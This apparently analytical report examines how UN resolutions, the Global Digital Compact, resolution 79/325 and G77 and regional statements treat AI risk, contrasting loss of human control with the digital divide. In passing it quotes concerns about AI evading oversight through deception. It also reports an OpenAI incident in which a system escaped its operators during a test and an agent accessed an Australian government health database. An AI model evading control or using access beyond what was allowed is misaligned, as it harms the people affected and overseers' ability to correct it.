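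Safety remained in some of the smaller proposals. The Body wanted governments to share reports of serious AI incidents voluntarily, and it wanted one of the two policy meetings it proposed for each year to focus more on risks. It suggested risk thresholds as an early topic for the AI office. The global fund would have paid for testing tools as well as computing power, so the same money would have addressed both accounts of AI risk.

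### How "safe, secure and trustworthy" lost its reference to control

The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" came into UN resolutions from documents that dealt with advanced AI more directly. On 21 July 2023, three days after the Security Council meeting, the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven AI companies under that heading. The companies agreed to test their models for dangers including the ability to "self-replicate", or copy themselves. The G7 used the phrase for its Hiroshima Process on 30 October, the day President Joe Biden signed an executive order on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI.

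Biden's order required developers of certain powerful models to give the government their safety test results. It defined these models partly by the dangers they could pose, including the "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The order also dealt with discrimination, privacy, fake content, jobs and biological weapons, so in American policy in late 2023 the phrase covered loss of control along with many other concerns.

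Five months later the United States brought the phrase to the General Assembly. UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* reported that more than 120 other states co-sponsored or backed the American draft, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. Early sponsors included Brazil, Kenya and South Africa. SC Media's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use* reported that Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador, spoke of "existential, universal challenges" when she introduced the draft. Her example was deepfakes that could distort political debate.

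The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (Resolution 78/265, 2024) defines such systems as civilian AI systems that are human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive, respectful of human rights and international law, protective of privacy, "sustainable development oriented" and responsible. A system that resists correction would fail some of these criteria, such as reliability, but the definition does not require that people be able to stop a system.

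The preamble attributes the risks to "improper or malicious" design, development, deployment and use, but misalignment can occur without impropriety or malice. The harms it lists are mostly wider digital divides, discrimination, violations of rights and obstacles to the Sustainable Development Goals, with accidents and malicious actors at the end.

China sponsored a second resolution, 78/311, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reported that it had over 140 sponsors and American support, and that China's ambassador contrasted its focus on capacity-building with the "more general" American text. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) removed privacy, sustainable development and responsibility from the definition. It kept the reference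 to improper or malicious use, but replaced the list of resulting harms with "potential risks and challenges".

The preambles indicate which hazards each sponsor recognised. The numbered operative paragraphs, where the Assembly asks governments and others to act, better indicate which of those hazards it wanted addressed.

| Hazard | What 78/265 asks for | What 78/311 asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Checks for bias in data and in the testing of systems | "Proactive measures" against racism and algorithmic bias |
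| Invasion of privacy | Protection of personal data during testing and use | No specific measure |
| Fake content | Labels, watermarks and media literacy | No specific measure |
| Harm to workers | Research on labour markets and help for affected workers | Training |
| Misuse | Ways for users and outsiders to report it | No specific measure |
| Unequal access | Finance, technology transfer and infrastructure | The same, in more detail |
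| Systems that evade control | General risk testing; human review of automated decisions | No specific measure |

The American text is the more useful of the two for somebody worried about loss of control. It encourages testing before deployment, incident reporting afterwards and better security for AI systems. It also calls on states and others to "refrain from or cease" using systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law or that pose undue risks to those rights. That clause could cover an uncontrollable system, but it applies only to use, and the danger may begin while a company is still developing and testing a model.

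78/265 uses "human oversight" in a narrow sense. Its examples are review of automated decisions, alternatives in which a human decides, and redress for people harmed by a decision. Like the OECD's override clause, these assume that the system allows people to step in. In another paragraph, the Assembly said that the safety standard should "promote, not hinder, digital transformation" and fair access to its benefits.

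Both sponsors already knew about the risk of losing control of AI. The United States had named evasion of control in its own executive order, and Zhang had raised the danger in the Security Council a year before his country's resolution. Both countries also signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 states and the EU acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The American resolution covered the risk only under a broad standard. The Chinese resolution went further and discussed the AI divide instead, although a resolution about capacity-building had less reason to discuss loss of control.

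The request for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI also reflects the sponsor's priorities. Around the time the Assembly adopted the text, China's ambassador criticised proposed American limits on investment in Chinese AI.

Governments used the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" again in 2025 without defining it, and by then President Donald Trump had revoked Biden's order. The programme for the first Global Dialogue, as Digital Watch listed it, grouped the phrase with "interoperability and compatibility of approaches", meaning that different countries' rules should work together. It listed human oversight separately, under human rights, so delegates could spend the whole session on safe AI discussing technical standards for trade.

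### What changed between drafts of the Compact

Several drafts of the Global Digital Compact are public, and they show in more detail how the wording changed. Sweden and Zambia, which led the negotiations, released the first version, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), on 1 April 2024. Its chapter on AI opened by warning that emerging technologies were creating "new risks for humanity, some of which are yet unknown".

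That draft gave the warning some institutional support by proposing a scientific panel and an annual dialogue. The panel would report every six months and "as necessary, provide early warning". The dialogue would include experts from government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, and participants would promote safety standards developed through the international AI safety summits that had begun at Bletchley. The draft also included a fund for AI and sustainable development, with a target of 100 million dollars at its launch in 2025.

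The co-facilitators released a revised draft on 15 May, which appears in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024). They moved the sentence about risks for humanity to the introduction, where it applied to emerging technologies in general. They also removed the early-warning role and the six-monthly schedule. The panel would instead help to identify "mitigation measures", and the draft now referred to "effective human oversight". Safety officials kept a place in a proposed contact group of government experts "responsible for AI safety and governance". The fund stayed at 100 million dollars.

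The revised draft also changed the relation between safety and development. According to its principle on responsible technology, emerging technologies could "turbocharge development if they are safe, secure and trustworthy". This is reasonable, since unsafe AI would do little for poor countries, but it values safety mainly as a means to development and gives negotiators no reason to treat a rare catastrophe differently from an unreliable product.

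Governments dropped the contact group from the final text. The Compact's AI provisions, reproduced in ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, instead create a Global Dialogue for governments and "all relevant stakeholders". They also task the Scientific Panel with producing "evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments" and call for "robust human oversight" of AI systems. In the introduction, governments kept the wording about new risks for humanity and added a commitment to ensure human oversight of technology.

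The negotiations therefore strengthened the language on oversight but weakened the procedures for noticing a new danger. A panel can still warn governments in an ordinary report, but it has no duty to do so quickly. Developing countries also lost the fund, which governments replaced with a request that the Secretary-General develop options for voluntary financing. As with UNESCO's recommendation, the most specific commitments disappeared from both accounts of AI risk.

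The drafts do not show who asked for each deletion. A fair objection to building the dialogue around safety institutes was that few countries had them. The Advisory Body's final report listed only six countries and the EU as having dedicated AI institutes or offices. A meeting led by institute staff would have repeated the exclusion that developing countries were complaining about. That objection does not apply to early warning, which countries without their own testers would have needed most.

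The Advisory Body's detailed advice came too late to have much effect on the Global Digital Compact. Sweden and Zambia had already circulated a third revision, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), on 11 July, for states to accept by not objecting. The Body published its report on 19 September, and the Assembly adopted the Compact three days later as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broader agreement on international cooperation. The Assembly voted not to consider Russia's last-minute amendment to the Pact on non-interference in states' domestic affairs.

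### What resolution 79/325 kept

In the Compact, governments promised to create a panel and a dialogue but left their design to later talks. They settled the design in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which covers only non-military AI. The Panel's experts are to assess existing research on AI's "opportunities, risks and impacts". The Dialogue has a development purpose, and neither body's mandate mentions catastrophe or loss of control.

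The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), a June draft, already contained both the development purpose and the general reference to risk. Later changes mostly expanded the development side. The June draft listed one of the Dialogue's topics only as "capacity gaps". By August, that topic had grown to about 40 words on training, access to AI applications and high-performance computing in developing countries. Governments also added a topic on open-source AI and a paragraph on capacity-building across the UN system.

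The resolution omitted several of the Advisory Body's ideas on safety. Governments chose one meeting a year instead of two, so no meeting would focus on risks. They also left out the sharing of information about AI incidents. The Body wanted the Panel to survey AI capabilities and uncertainties as well as risks, but the resolution mentions neither capabilities nor uncertainties. The Panel may analyse existing research, but its annual report must be "non-prescriptive", so it cannot tell governments which safety measures to adopt.

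Governments were more careful to protect the experts' independence. The adopted resolution requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, which the June draft had only encouraged. It bars UN system employees from the Panel and allows no more than two members from the same country or organisation. It also lets the Panel publish thematic briefs "as it deems necessary", which partly makes up for the lost early-warning role. The Panel's September 2026 brief on the OpenAI incident would have been difficult to publish under a mandate limited to one report a year.

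In UN texts, governments promised to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, a phrase so broad that they could keep the promise without addressing loss of control. But they also asked independent experts to assess "risks", and that general term let the experts include loss of control, which a negotiated list of approved risks could easily have excluded.

### Two expert reports outside the negotiations

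Experts had already put stronger proposals before the UN. In 2023 its disaster-risk office, UNDRR, published *Existential Risk and Rapid Technological Change*, a study it had commissioned for a review of the Sendai Framework, the UN's 2015 agreement on reducing disaster risk. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, did most of the work. The study treated advanced AI and biotechnology as possible sources of existential catastrophe. It proposed that governments apply disaster-prevention methods to them, with more research into the risks, investment in safety and international cooperation.

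The study, subtitled *Advancing Risk-Informed Development*, argued that development plans should account for risks that could undo decades of progress, as a city plans for floods. People who worried about existential risk were thus using the development agenda to bring their concern into the UN. They named the danger while doing so, so development language did not require leaving it out.

Governments finished the Sendai review with a political declaration in May 2023, but they did not take up the study's case on AI. One difficulty was that the diplomats and officials involved mostly dealt with earthquakes, storms and epidemics, and within months the UN had created a separate Advisory Body for AI.

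*Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, published in May 2025, made the most direct proposals. It was sponsored by the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, an association of former Assembly presidents who have prestige but cannot table a resolution. The futurist Jerome Glenn chaired the expert panel that wrote it, whose members included Bengio, Russell and Tallinn. The panel warned that AGI could arrive within the decade and that people might lose control of it. It also discussed global inequality and the benefits that poorer countries could miss.

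The experts wanted the General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI. They asked it to consider a global observatory to track progress and give early warnings, a system for certifying AGI as safe, a UN framework convention, and a study of whether to create an AGI agency. The Advisory Body had postponed the question of an agency eight months earlier.

Resolution 79/325 came three months after the report and contains none of its five proposals. The report was poorly timed, since negotiators were already working on drafts of the text that the Compact required. It also proposed a treaty and possible enforcement when governments had just agreed on a non-prescriptive panel. The proposed observatory came closest to being realised, because the new Scientific Panel could follow research on advanced AI and report its findings. However, the panel had no mandate to inspect developers' models or certify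 them as safe.

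## Why do the G77 and regional bodies start from the digital divide?

Developing countries founded the G77 in 1964, at the first UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), to negotiate together on trade, finance and technology. They took up the digital divide long before AI became a diplomatic issue. At the World Summit on the Information Society, which met in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, governments promised an information society that was "people-centred, inclusive and development-oriented". G77 leaders still used almost the same words in 2023. When AI reached their agenda, they linked it to their existing demands for affordable internet connections, money and technology transfer.

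The group's diplomats spoke at least six times on the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel between September 2025 and July 2026. They did not mention loss of control, superintelligence or frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) in any of those six statements. The closest they came was to use general phrases such as "human oversight" and "systemic risks".

### What the G77 has asked for

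The G77's heads of state and government met in Cuba in September 2023 for a summit on science and technology. Their *Havana Declaration on "Current Development Challenges"* (2023) mentions AI in one of its 47 paragraphs, where a passage on internet connections for poor and rural areas ends with a call for "more equitable development, access and use" of AI. Two other paragraphs matter more for later arguments about safety. In them, the leaders rejected "technological monopolies" and opposed any restrictions on developing countries' access to digital equipment and technology.

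Guterres had warned the Security Council of catastrophic and existential risks from AI two months earlier, so anyone who followed the UN could have known about the warning. But the declaration omits these risks, and nothing in it indicates that the leaders considered them. There is no evidence that they recast the risks as a development issue.

In January 2026, when governments began planning the Dialogue, the G77 listed the qualities it wanted AI to have, including reliability and explainability, but did not use the words "safe" or "risk". A month later the General Assembly voted on the 40 members of the Scientific Panel. The G77 supported them, regretted that there had to be a vote, and asked the Panel to assess AI's "risks, opportunities, and governance" and give advice that would help ensure fair access. It also hoped that scientific guidance would help developing countries "manage risks",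 repeating almost word for word a sentence that Iraq had read out for the G77 the previous September. Such agreed language reveals little about what either chair thought of the dangers.

In April 2026 the G77 commented on the Dialogue's draft programme, asking for more time on the Sustainable Development Goals, the proposed Global Fund, data centres' use of energy and water, and the accountability of companies. It also wanted to discuss "unilateral coercive measures", the UN's usual term for sanctions that states impose without the Security Council. It did not ask for a discussion of control, but it complained that delegates would have too little time with the Panel's experts and asked for other chances to meet them. This suggests that the G77 was not trying to avoid the science, although in April nobody outside the Panel knew what the Panel would report.

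The G77 used its strongest language on danger in May 2026, when it spoke of "profound risks" and argued that voluntary approaches were "insufficient to address systemic risks". Under the EU's AI Act, "systemic risk" refers to dangers from the most capable models, and the code of practice for companies includes loss of control among them. The G77 probably meant something else, because it went straight on to ask for safeguards against "discrimination, bias, exclusion and other potential harms". At most, it absorbed the term "systemic risks" into its own concerns.

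The G77's foreign ministers also adopt a declaration each September. The G77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2025) has more than 300 paragraphs, and in the tenth the ministers called poverty "the greatest global challenge". They met again on 25 September 2026, two days after the Security Council had discussed the possible loss of human control over AI. The opening of the G77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2026) is nearly the same as the year before, and in one long paragraph the ministers only changed "eighty years" to "eighty-one". When diplomats work from last year's text, they keep poverty in by default and add a new danger only if somebody argues for it.

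Uruguay made the group's best case in a speech for the G77 in Geneva in July 2026. It accepted that human oversight and safeguards are essential, but argued that such principles "must be accompanied by concrete support" so that every country can carry them out. On this view, a country cannot have AI safety without capacity. For example, a rule on human oversight of a hospital's AI system needs a regulator to enforce it, engineers who can examine the system, and a hospital with reliable electricity. Uruguay added that the next AI divide would be about who has the capacity to shape the technology, as well as who has access to it.

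This argument is persuasive for harms that arise where people use AI, such as a bad diagnosis or a biased loan decision. It is much less persuasive for a system that escapes its operators during a test in California, because a better-equipped regulator in Montevideo could not have prevented the escape. Institutions also take years to build, and the Panel's warning was about systems that already existed.

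### How well the reasons hold up

The concentration of computing power is the bloc's best-documented reason for starting from the digital divide. According to the Scientific Panel, the United States and China together hold 90% of the capacity in the largest known AI clusters. In May the G77 attributed the concentration to countries and companies "mainly from the North". That description fits the United States, but China negotiates alongside the group and has 1.5 times as much of this capacity as all other countries except the United States combined.

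Concentration could also lead a government to give loss of control a low priority even if it believed the warning. Most developing countries have no frontier developer to regulate, but they can improve their own universities and power supply. The G77 has not made this argument in its statements. A good reply is that a bloc of more than 130 states could press the countries that do have frontier developers to act. Small island states produce very little greenhouse gas, and they have spent decades pressing larger countries to cut their emissions.

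Exclusion from rule-making is harder to measure. In 2024, the UN's High-level Advisory Body checked which countries had joined seven initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles, a G7 statement and the Bletchley Declaration. Only the G7 members had joined all seven, and 118 countries had joined none. UNCTAD publicised the figure of 118 excluded countries in 2025.

Some of this result was inevitable given the choice of initiatives, since a country cannot join a G7 statement just by asking. The count also leaves out UNESCO's recommendation, which almost every country adopted. By July 2026 the count was a poor guide to who took part in the talks. CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, reported in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026) that 163 countries sent delegations to the Dialogue.

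But a country can attend meetings without having a say in decisions. In September 2026 the United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The other 191 UN members had no part in it, though such incidents can affect any country with computers. Their exclusion supports the G77's complaint better than the count of 118 does.

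Dependence on foreign systems is also a reasonable fear, though the usual evidence for it is rough. Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, cited a web traffic analysis by the American think tank RAND, which found that American language models received about 93% of visits to the main chatbot sites in August 2025 and Chinese models about 6%. These figures leave out open models that people download and run on their own computers, the best of which are Chinese. The South Centre recommends open-source AI partly because it avoids "lock-in" to one company's technology. However, a country still needs computers to run a downloaded model, and the civil-society groups Lean wrote about pointed out that open models often depend on closed systems for hosting.

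The South Centre also wants developing countries to take part in setting "safety approaches and evaluation frameworks". This would help with either account of AI risk. But a country can also be affected by AI systems it did not buy. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Governments with weaker computer security are presumably easier targets, which would give developing countries a reason to worry about loss of control whether or not their own citizens use AI.

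The fear that safety rules will restrict access has the longest history. In the early talks on the Pact for the Future, the G77 called one draft's heavy qualifications on technology transfer "unacceptable". In 2025, its ministers said that measures against climate change should not become a "disguised restriction on international trade". According to CADE's *G77 and China outline priorities for WSIS+20 review*, the group also asked that sustainability not become a barrier to development in digital policy. Diplomats with this experience probably see a proposal to slow down AI as another case of rich countries citing a common danger to justify rules that burden poorer ones.

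In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world, and the Trump administration abandoned it that May. In its 2026 statement, the G77 asked for careful examination of measures that "restrict technology flows". The American rule is good evidence that a government will limit access in the name of security, but weaker evidence that rules on loss of control would do the same, because its main motive was to keep chips and powerful models away from China.

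How much a restriction on AI would affect developing countries depends on what it restricts. A licence requirement for training the largest models would fall on a few companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, and would barely affect a university in Dhaka. A ban on releasing open models or limits on chip exports would affect that university directly. The G77 treats restrictions as a single problem in its statements, so it is hard to tell whether the group would oppose the licence requirement.

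How much a country would lose from restricted access is also uncertain. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report, contains two very different estimates. The International Monetary Fund thought AI could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years under the right conditions. The World Bank suggested developing countries could achieve a century of development in a decade if they closed their gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. A delay of a year or two would matter far more under the second estimate.

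### What the regional organisations put first

The regional texts vary more than the G77's statements. The African Union (AU) adopted its Continental AI Strategy in July 2024 and planned to carry it out between 2025 and 2030. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024 and an expanded guide on generative AI in 2025. Latin American and Caribbean ministers agreed declarations in Santiago in 2023 and Montevideo in 2024. The Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO) is based in Riyadh, and its members include Saudi Arabia, Nigeria, Pakistan and Bangladesh. It helped launch the Riyadh AI Call for Action in 2022 and released an online tool for checking the ethics of AI systems in 2025.

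| Texts | What comes first | Does loss of control appear? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU strategy | Development, in fields such as farming, health and education | Not among the five focus areas, though one is to minimise risks | Infrastructure, data, skills, investment and national rules |
| ASEAN guides | Responsible use of AI by companies | Not among six listed risks of generative AI, but "safety and alignment" research is a policy area | Voluntary company practices, testing and incident reporting |
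| Santiago and Montevideo declarations | Ethics and human rights, with attention to the region's own cultures | Not as a separate theme; the ministers drew on UNESCO's recommendation | Regional cooperation, with a shared roadmap |
| DCO's Riyadh call and ethics tool | The digital divide | Not among the call's seven commitments | Cooperation, and self-assessment by developers and users |

The AU and the DCO follow the G77 most closely in starting from the digital divide. The AU's strategy is a plan for building an industry, so it is mostly about what Africa lacks. Latin American ministers started from ethics. They used UNESCO's recommendation as their model, so they also adopted its general approach to human oversight.

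ASEAN is the exception. Its members include some fairly poor countries, but its guides are mainly manuals for companies. A company is supposed to consider how likely and how severe a harm would be, then decide whether a person should make each decision, supervise the system, or leave it to run alone. Like the OECD's override clause, this approach assumes that a supervisor who steps in will succeed. The expanded guide also recommends research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.

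The likely reason is Singapore. ASEAN's guides closely follow frameworks that Singapore had already written for its own companies, and Singapore's technical expertise and existing draft apparently influenced the text more than the region's average income did. Singapore also has an AI safety institute, and in October 2025 ASEAN's leaders endorsed a regional AI safety network.

BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, overlaps with several of these organisations. Its leaders adopted a declaration in New Delhi on 12 September 2026. They recognised AI's "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development, according to *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (Zhang, 2026).

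### China's capacity-building diplomacy

China is the only leading AI power that negotiates alongside the G77, and it has turned the bloc's main demand into a diplomatic programme. After the General Assembly adopted its resolution on capacity-building in July 2024, China set up the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, an informal group of states at the UN that support the cause. China now leads the group with Zambia.

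By May 2026 the group had held four open meetings and three workshops in China, with nearly 200 participants, according to *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (Fu, 2026). That is about one participant per UN member state, so the group has probably had little effect on the AI divide. In the same speech, Fu told the group that AI must not become "a game of the rich countries and the wealthy", but he did not mention loss of control.

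Four months later, Fu called in the Security Council for giving development and security equal weight, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report for Xinhua (Shang and Tan, 2026). He had left security out of the earlier speech. The choice of meeting seems to explain the difference better than a change of mind, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring a government's whole view from a text on capacity-building.

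China's larger project is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, and the body is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, but WAICO was still settling its leadership and internal rules, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy.

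Under its founding agreement, the organisation should make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", Botswana Daily News (2026) reported. This wording allows work on control but does not require it. The practical help offered so far has mostly been for building capacity. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), from Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at a Beijing university, reported that China would provide 5,000 specialised AI training places for developing countries, a far bigger programme than the workshops.

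WAICO is awkward for the G77, which insists that the UN is the most legitimate forum and has criticised approaches that sideline it. With 37 members, WAICO includes only a minority of the bloc. Guterres still attended the signing and spoke the next day at China's conference in Shanghai. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026), a UN News report, said that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated training centres for a separate UN-supported network. Guterres told the conference that a third of humanity was still offline. He also asked governments to agree common approaches to testing AI, so the UN's offer combined capacity-building with safety more clearly than China's did.

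### Who in the South disagrees?

Some of the sharpest critics of the present order are civil-society groups in developing countries. Two networks, the Global Digital Justice Forum (45 organisations) and the Global South Alliance (26 organisations), published their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) just before the Dialogue. According to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026), they said that a few American and Chinese corporations control "over 90 %" of AI data centre capacity. This is close to the Panel's combined figure for the two countries, though the Panel's figure is based on where data centres are located rather than who owns them. Unlike the G77, the two networks named China as part of the problem.

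The networks also asked for limits that many G77 governments would dislike. They want a worldwide moratorium on selling and using AI systems that seriously threaten human rights, such as spyware, social scoring and remote biometric recognition. Governments, in the South as well as the North, are the main buyers of these systems. The networks also want a binding treaty on multinational companies and a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, to give researchers in developing countries shared computing power.

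The networks asked developers to follow the precautionary principle, which means acting against a serious possible harm before there is full proof of it. Supporters of the loss-of-control warning make much the same argument. But the moratorium applies to sale and use, so a company could still train a dangerous model and test it privately. Of the items on the list, autonomous weapons are the closest to a system that acts without human direction. People whose starting concern is inequality can evidently support strict limits on AI, though these groups chose their limits to address surveillance and discrimination.

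Governments disagreed more openly in September 2026, when 128 delegations raised AI in the General Assembly's annual debate, up from five in 2022. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects many of their positions. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, and his counterpart from the Democratic Republic of Congo, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, both warned of a new divide growing out of the digital one. India defended each country's right to build its own models. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, linked Africa's say in AI rules to its critical minerals, which makers of AI hardware need. This was one of the few attempts to back the demand for a say with bargaining power.

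Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, came closest to rejecting the warning. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," he told the Assembly, though he added that people could also use AI to wage war. President Javier Milei of Argentina promised to limit the liability of companies that operate with AI agents and not to regulate AI in advance. He objected to governments controlling innovation at all, which had little to do with the digital divide.

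Pakistan took the most developed position between the two accounts. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his country took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but he set a condition: "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." He meant that a few countries or companies should not use a slowdown to control who gets the technology. This is pairing, and it also answers the question the G77's statements leave open, because it would allow a limit on frontier AI as long as the limit did not protect the countries already ahead. Some other Southern leaders went further and joined Finland and Norway's call, launched that week, for control of frontier models.

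These differences probably explain much of the bloc's silence on loss of control. The G77 works by consensus, and Nigeria and Argentina would be unlikely to accept a sentence endorsing a slowdown, even if Pakistan might support it. All three can agree on training, finance and a say in AI governance. A joint statement can therefore omit loss of control even when several of the governments behind it are concerned. In the Advisory Body's 2024 survey, experts from outside the Western group were more worried about AI acting on its own than Western experts were, which is consistent with this explanation.

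## How does drafting change what a text says about risk?

A single government can lead the writing of a UN resolution on AI, as the United States and China each did in 2024. For resolution 79/325, the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain led the work as "co-facilitators". They collected views from all delegations, wrote a first draft and revised it after each round of comments. They released an outline in February 2025 and five drafts between March and July. Readers can compare these versions to see when most of the changes to the wording on risk were made, but they can't tell which delegation asked for them.

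Six features of UN drafting could explain why loss of control seldom appears in texts that all governments accept: the need for consensus, reused wording, the mandate, the staff who support the talks, a preference for documented harms, and deliberately broad language. There is good evidence for reused wording and the mandate, but little for the influence of staff.

| Version of 79/325 | What the Panel would assess | Place of development in the Dialogue | Who would staff both bodies |
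|---|---|---|---|
| Outline, 28 February 2025 | Opportunities, capabilities, impacts and risks, with "early warnings" | One function among several | A UN secretariat, with help from UN agencies |
| First draft, 19 March | The same four, plus "model biases"; no early warnings | One task among several | UN staff, including from ITU, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies |
| Revision, 15 May | Existing research on opportunities, risks and impacts | One task of nine | The same |
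| Revision, 4 June | As in May | The overall purpose | UN staff, with no agency named |
| Adopted text, 26 August | As in May | The overall purpose | As in June |

### How consensus removes wording

Consensus favours governments that want a phrase left out, because any one of them can keep out a sentence on loss of control by continuing to object. Co-facilitators test for agreement with a "silence procedure", in which they circulate a final text that stands if nobody objects by a deadline. In a letter of 17 July, the two ambassadors, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), gave delegations until one o'clock the next afternoon to object.

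The UN General Assembly draft in that letter, from July, provided for "intergovernmental negotiations to elaborate a declaration" on priorities for AI governance. The text that governments adopted in August provides only for consultations to agree on "common understandings", presumably because someone objected to the earlier wording. The same thing happened with the Global Digital Compact a year earlier, when more than ten states objected under the silence procedure, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024). These cases are good evidence that consensus makes commitments vaguer, but weak evidence about loss of control, because the objections may have concerned something else.

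Consensus also does not easily explain the loss of the early-warning role. In the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the February outline, the Panel would scan the horizon and "offer early warnings on rapidly evolving AI technologies". Costa Rica and Spain left this out of their first draft, which governments did not discuss until 1 April, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). The two ambassadors had just spent weeks listening to delegations and may have expected objections, but no government had to veto the phrase in a draft. UNESCO's experts had likewise cut "catastrophic harms" before governments sent written comments. Consensus better explains the removal of "capabilities", which disappeared only after the April discussion.

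### Reused wording

Delegates have practical reasons to copy the wording of earlier resolutions. *Editing of resolutions at the United Nations* (UN, 2018), a guide for diplomats, advises anyone updating a resolution to download the adopted text and build on it, because this saves time and avoids mistakes.

Copying may also win support. In *The textual dynamics of international policymaking*, Arias (2025) studied UN resolutions from 1946 to 2018 and found that governments were more likely to support a resolution if it cited earlier ones, even after accounting for similarities in the text. She suggests that a citation signals that negotiators already agree and that the resolution fits a government's existing policy. Her data end before the first AI resolutions, and she measured citations rather than borrowed phrases, so her finding is only indirect evidence that copying wins support.

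Nearly all of the longer wording on "capacity gaps" in the adopted resolution was already in the United Nations draft of the Compact from June 2024, including the promise to "build capacity in high-performance computing and related skills in developing countries", so little of it was a new concession to those countries. The topic on "transparency, accountability and robust human oversight" came from the same draft. Even the topic on open-source software, open data and open AI models, which governments added in late June, repeats a list from the Compact.

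A diplomat who needs acceptable wording on AI will find plenty about development, a little about oversight and nothing about systems that resist correction. In resolution 79/325, governments recalled earlier resolutions, including one on technology and the Sustainable Development Goals, one on human rights and digital technology, and China's on capacity-building. The Bletchley Declaration mentioned unintended problems of control, but it was not a UN document, and most UN members had no part in writing it.

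Reuse explains why an omission persists. It cannot explain the first omission, when there was no earlier text on AI to copy.

### What a mandate settles in advance

The UN General Assembly listed the Dialogue's topics beneath its founding purpose of advancing the Sustainable Development Goals and closing digital divides. A delegate who wants to discuss control therefore has to do so in a meeting meant to promote development. This structure dates from June 2025. The May draft made development and safe AI separate tasks of equal rank, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025).

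The mandate left some choices to the co-chairs and speakers. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI is the first topic in the resolution, but the Dialogue's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, made it the third of their four themes, after AI's opportunities and the AI divide. Some speakers in Geneva still raised loss of control. A mandate is therefore good evidence of why an agenda looks as it does, but weaker evidence of what speakers will say.

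The sociologist Michel Callon offers one way to understand how a purpose like this takes over. In a 1986 study of scallop fishing in the French bay of Saint-Brieuc, he described three marine biologists who persuaded fishermen that their future catch depended on the biologists' research question. Callon called this translation, meaning that one person redefines other people's problems so that the solution has to go through him. Applied to AI, his theory predicts that developing countries will present capacity-building as the route to everyone's goals, including safety, as Uruguay did for the G77 in July 2026.

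The theory explains the June 2025 draft less well, because nobody outside the talks knows who moved development to the top, whereas Callon could name the people doing the persuading. The G77 is the obvious candidate, but Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) reported on 17 June, nearly two weeks after the change, that the bloc still could not support the draft. The bloc wanted arrangements that prioritised helping developing countries write their own AI policies and laws. If the G77 had asked for the new purpose, it thought the purpose was worth little without money and staff.

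### The exclusion of military AI

Governments also confined the Panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI, extending this restriction in stages. In April 2024, the AI chapter of the first United Nations draft of the Compact applied "non-military" only to the safety standards that the proposed dialogue would promote. By June 2024, the term applied to international efforts on safe AI in general. In late June 2025, the draft of UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 excluded "the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes" from the resolution's scope. By mid-July, the restriction also covered the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue.

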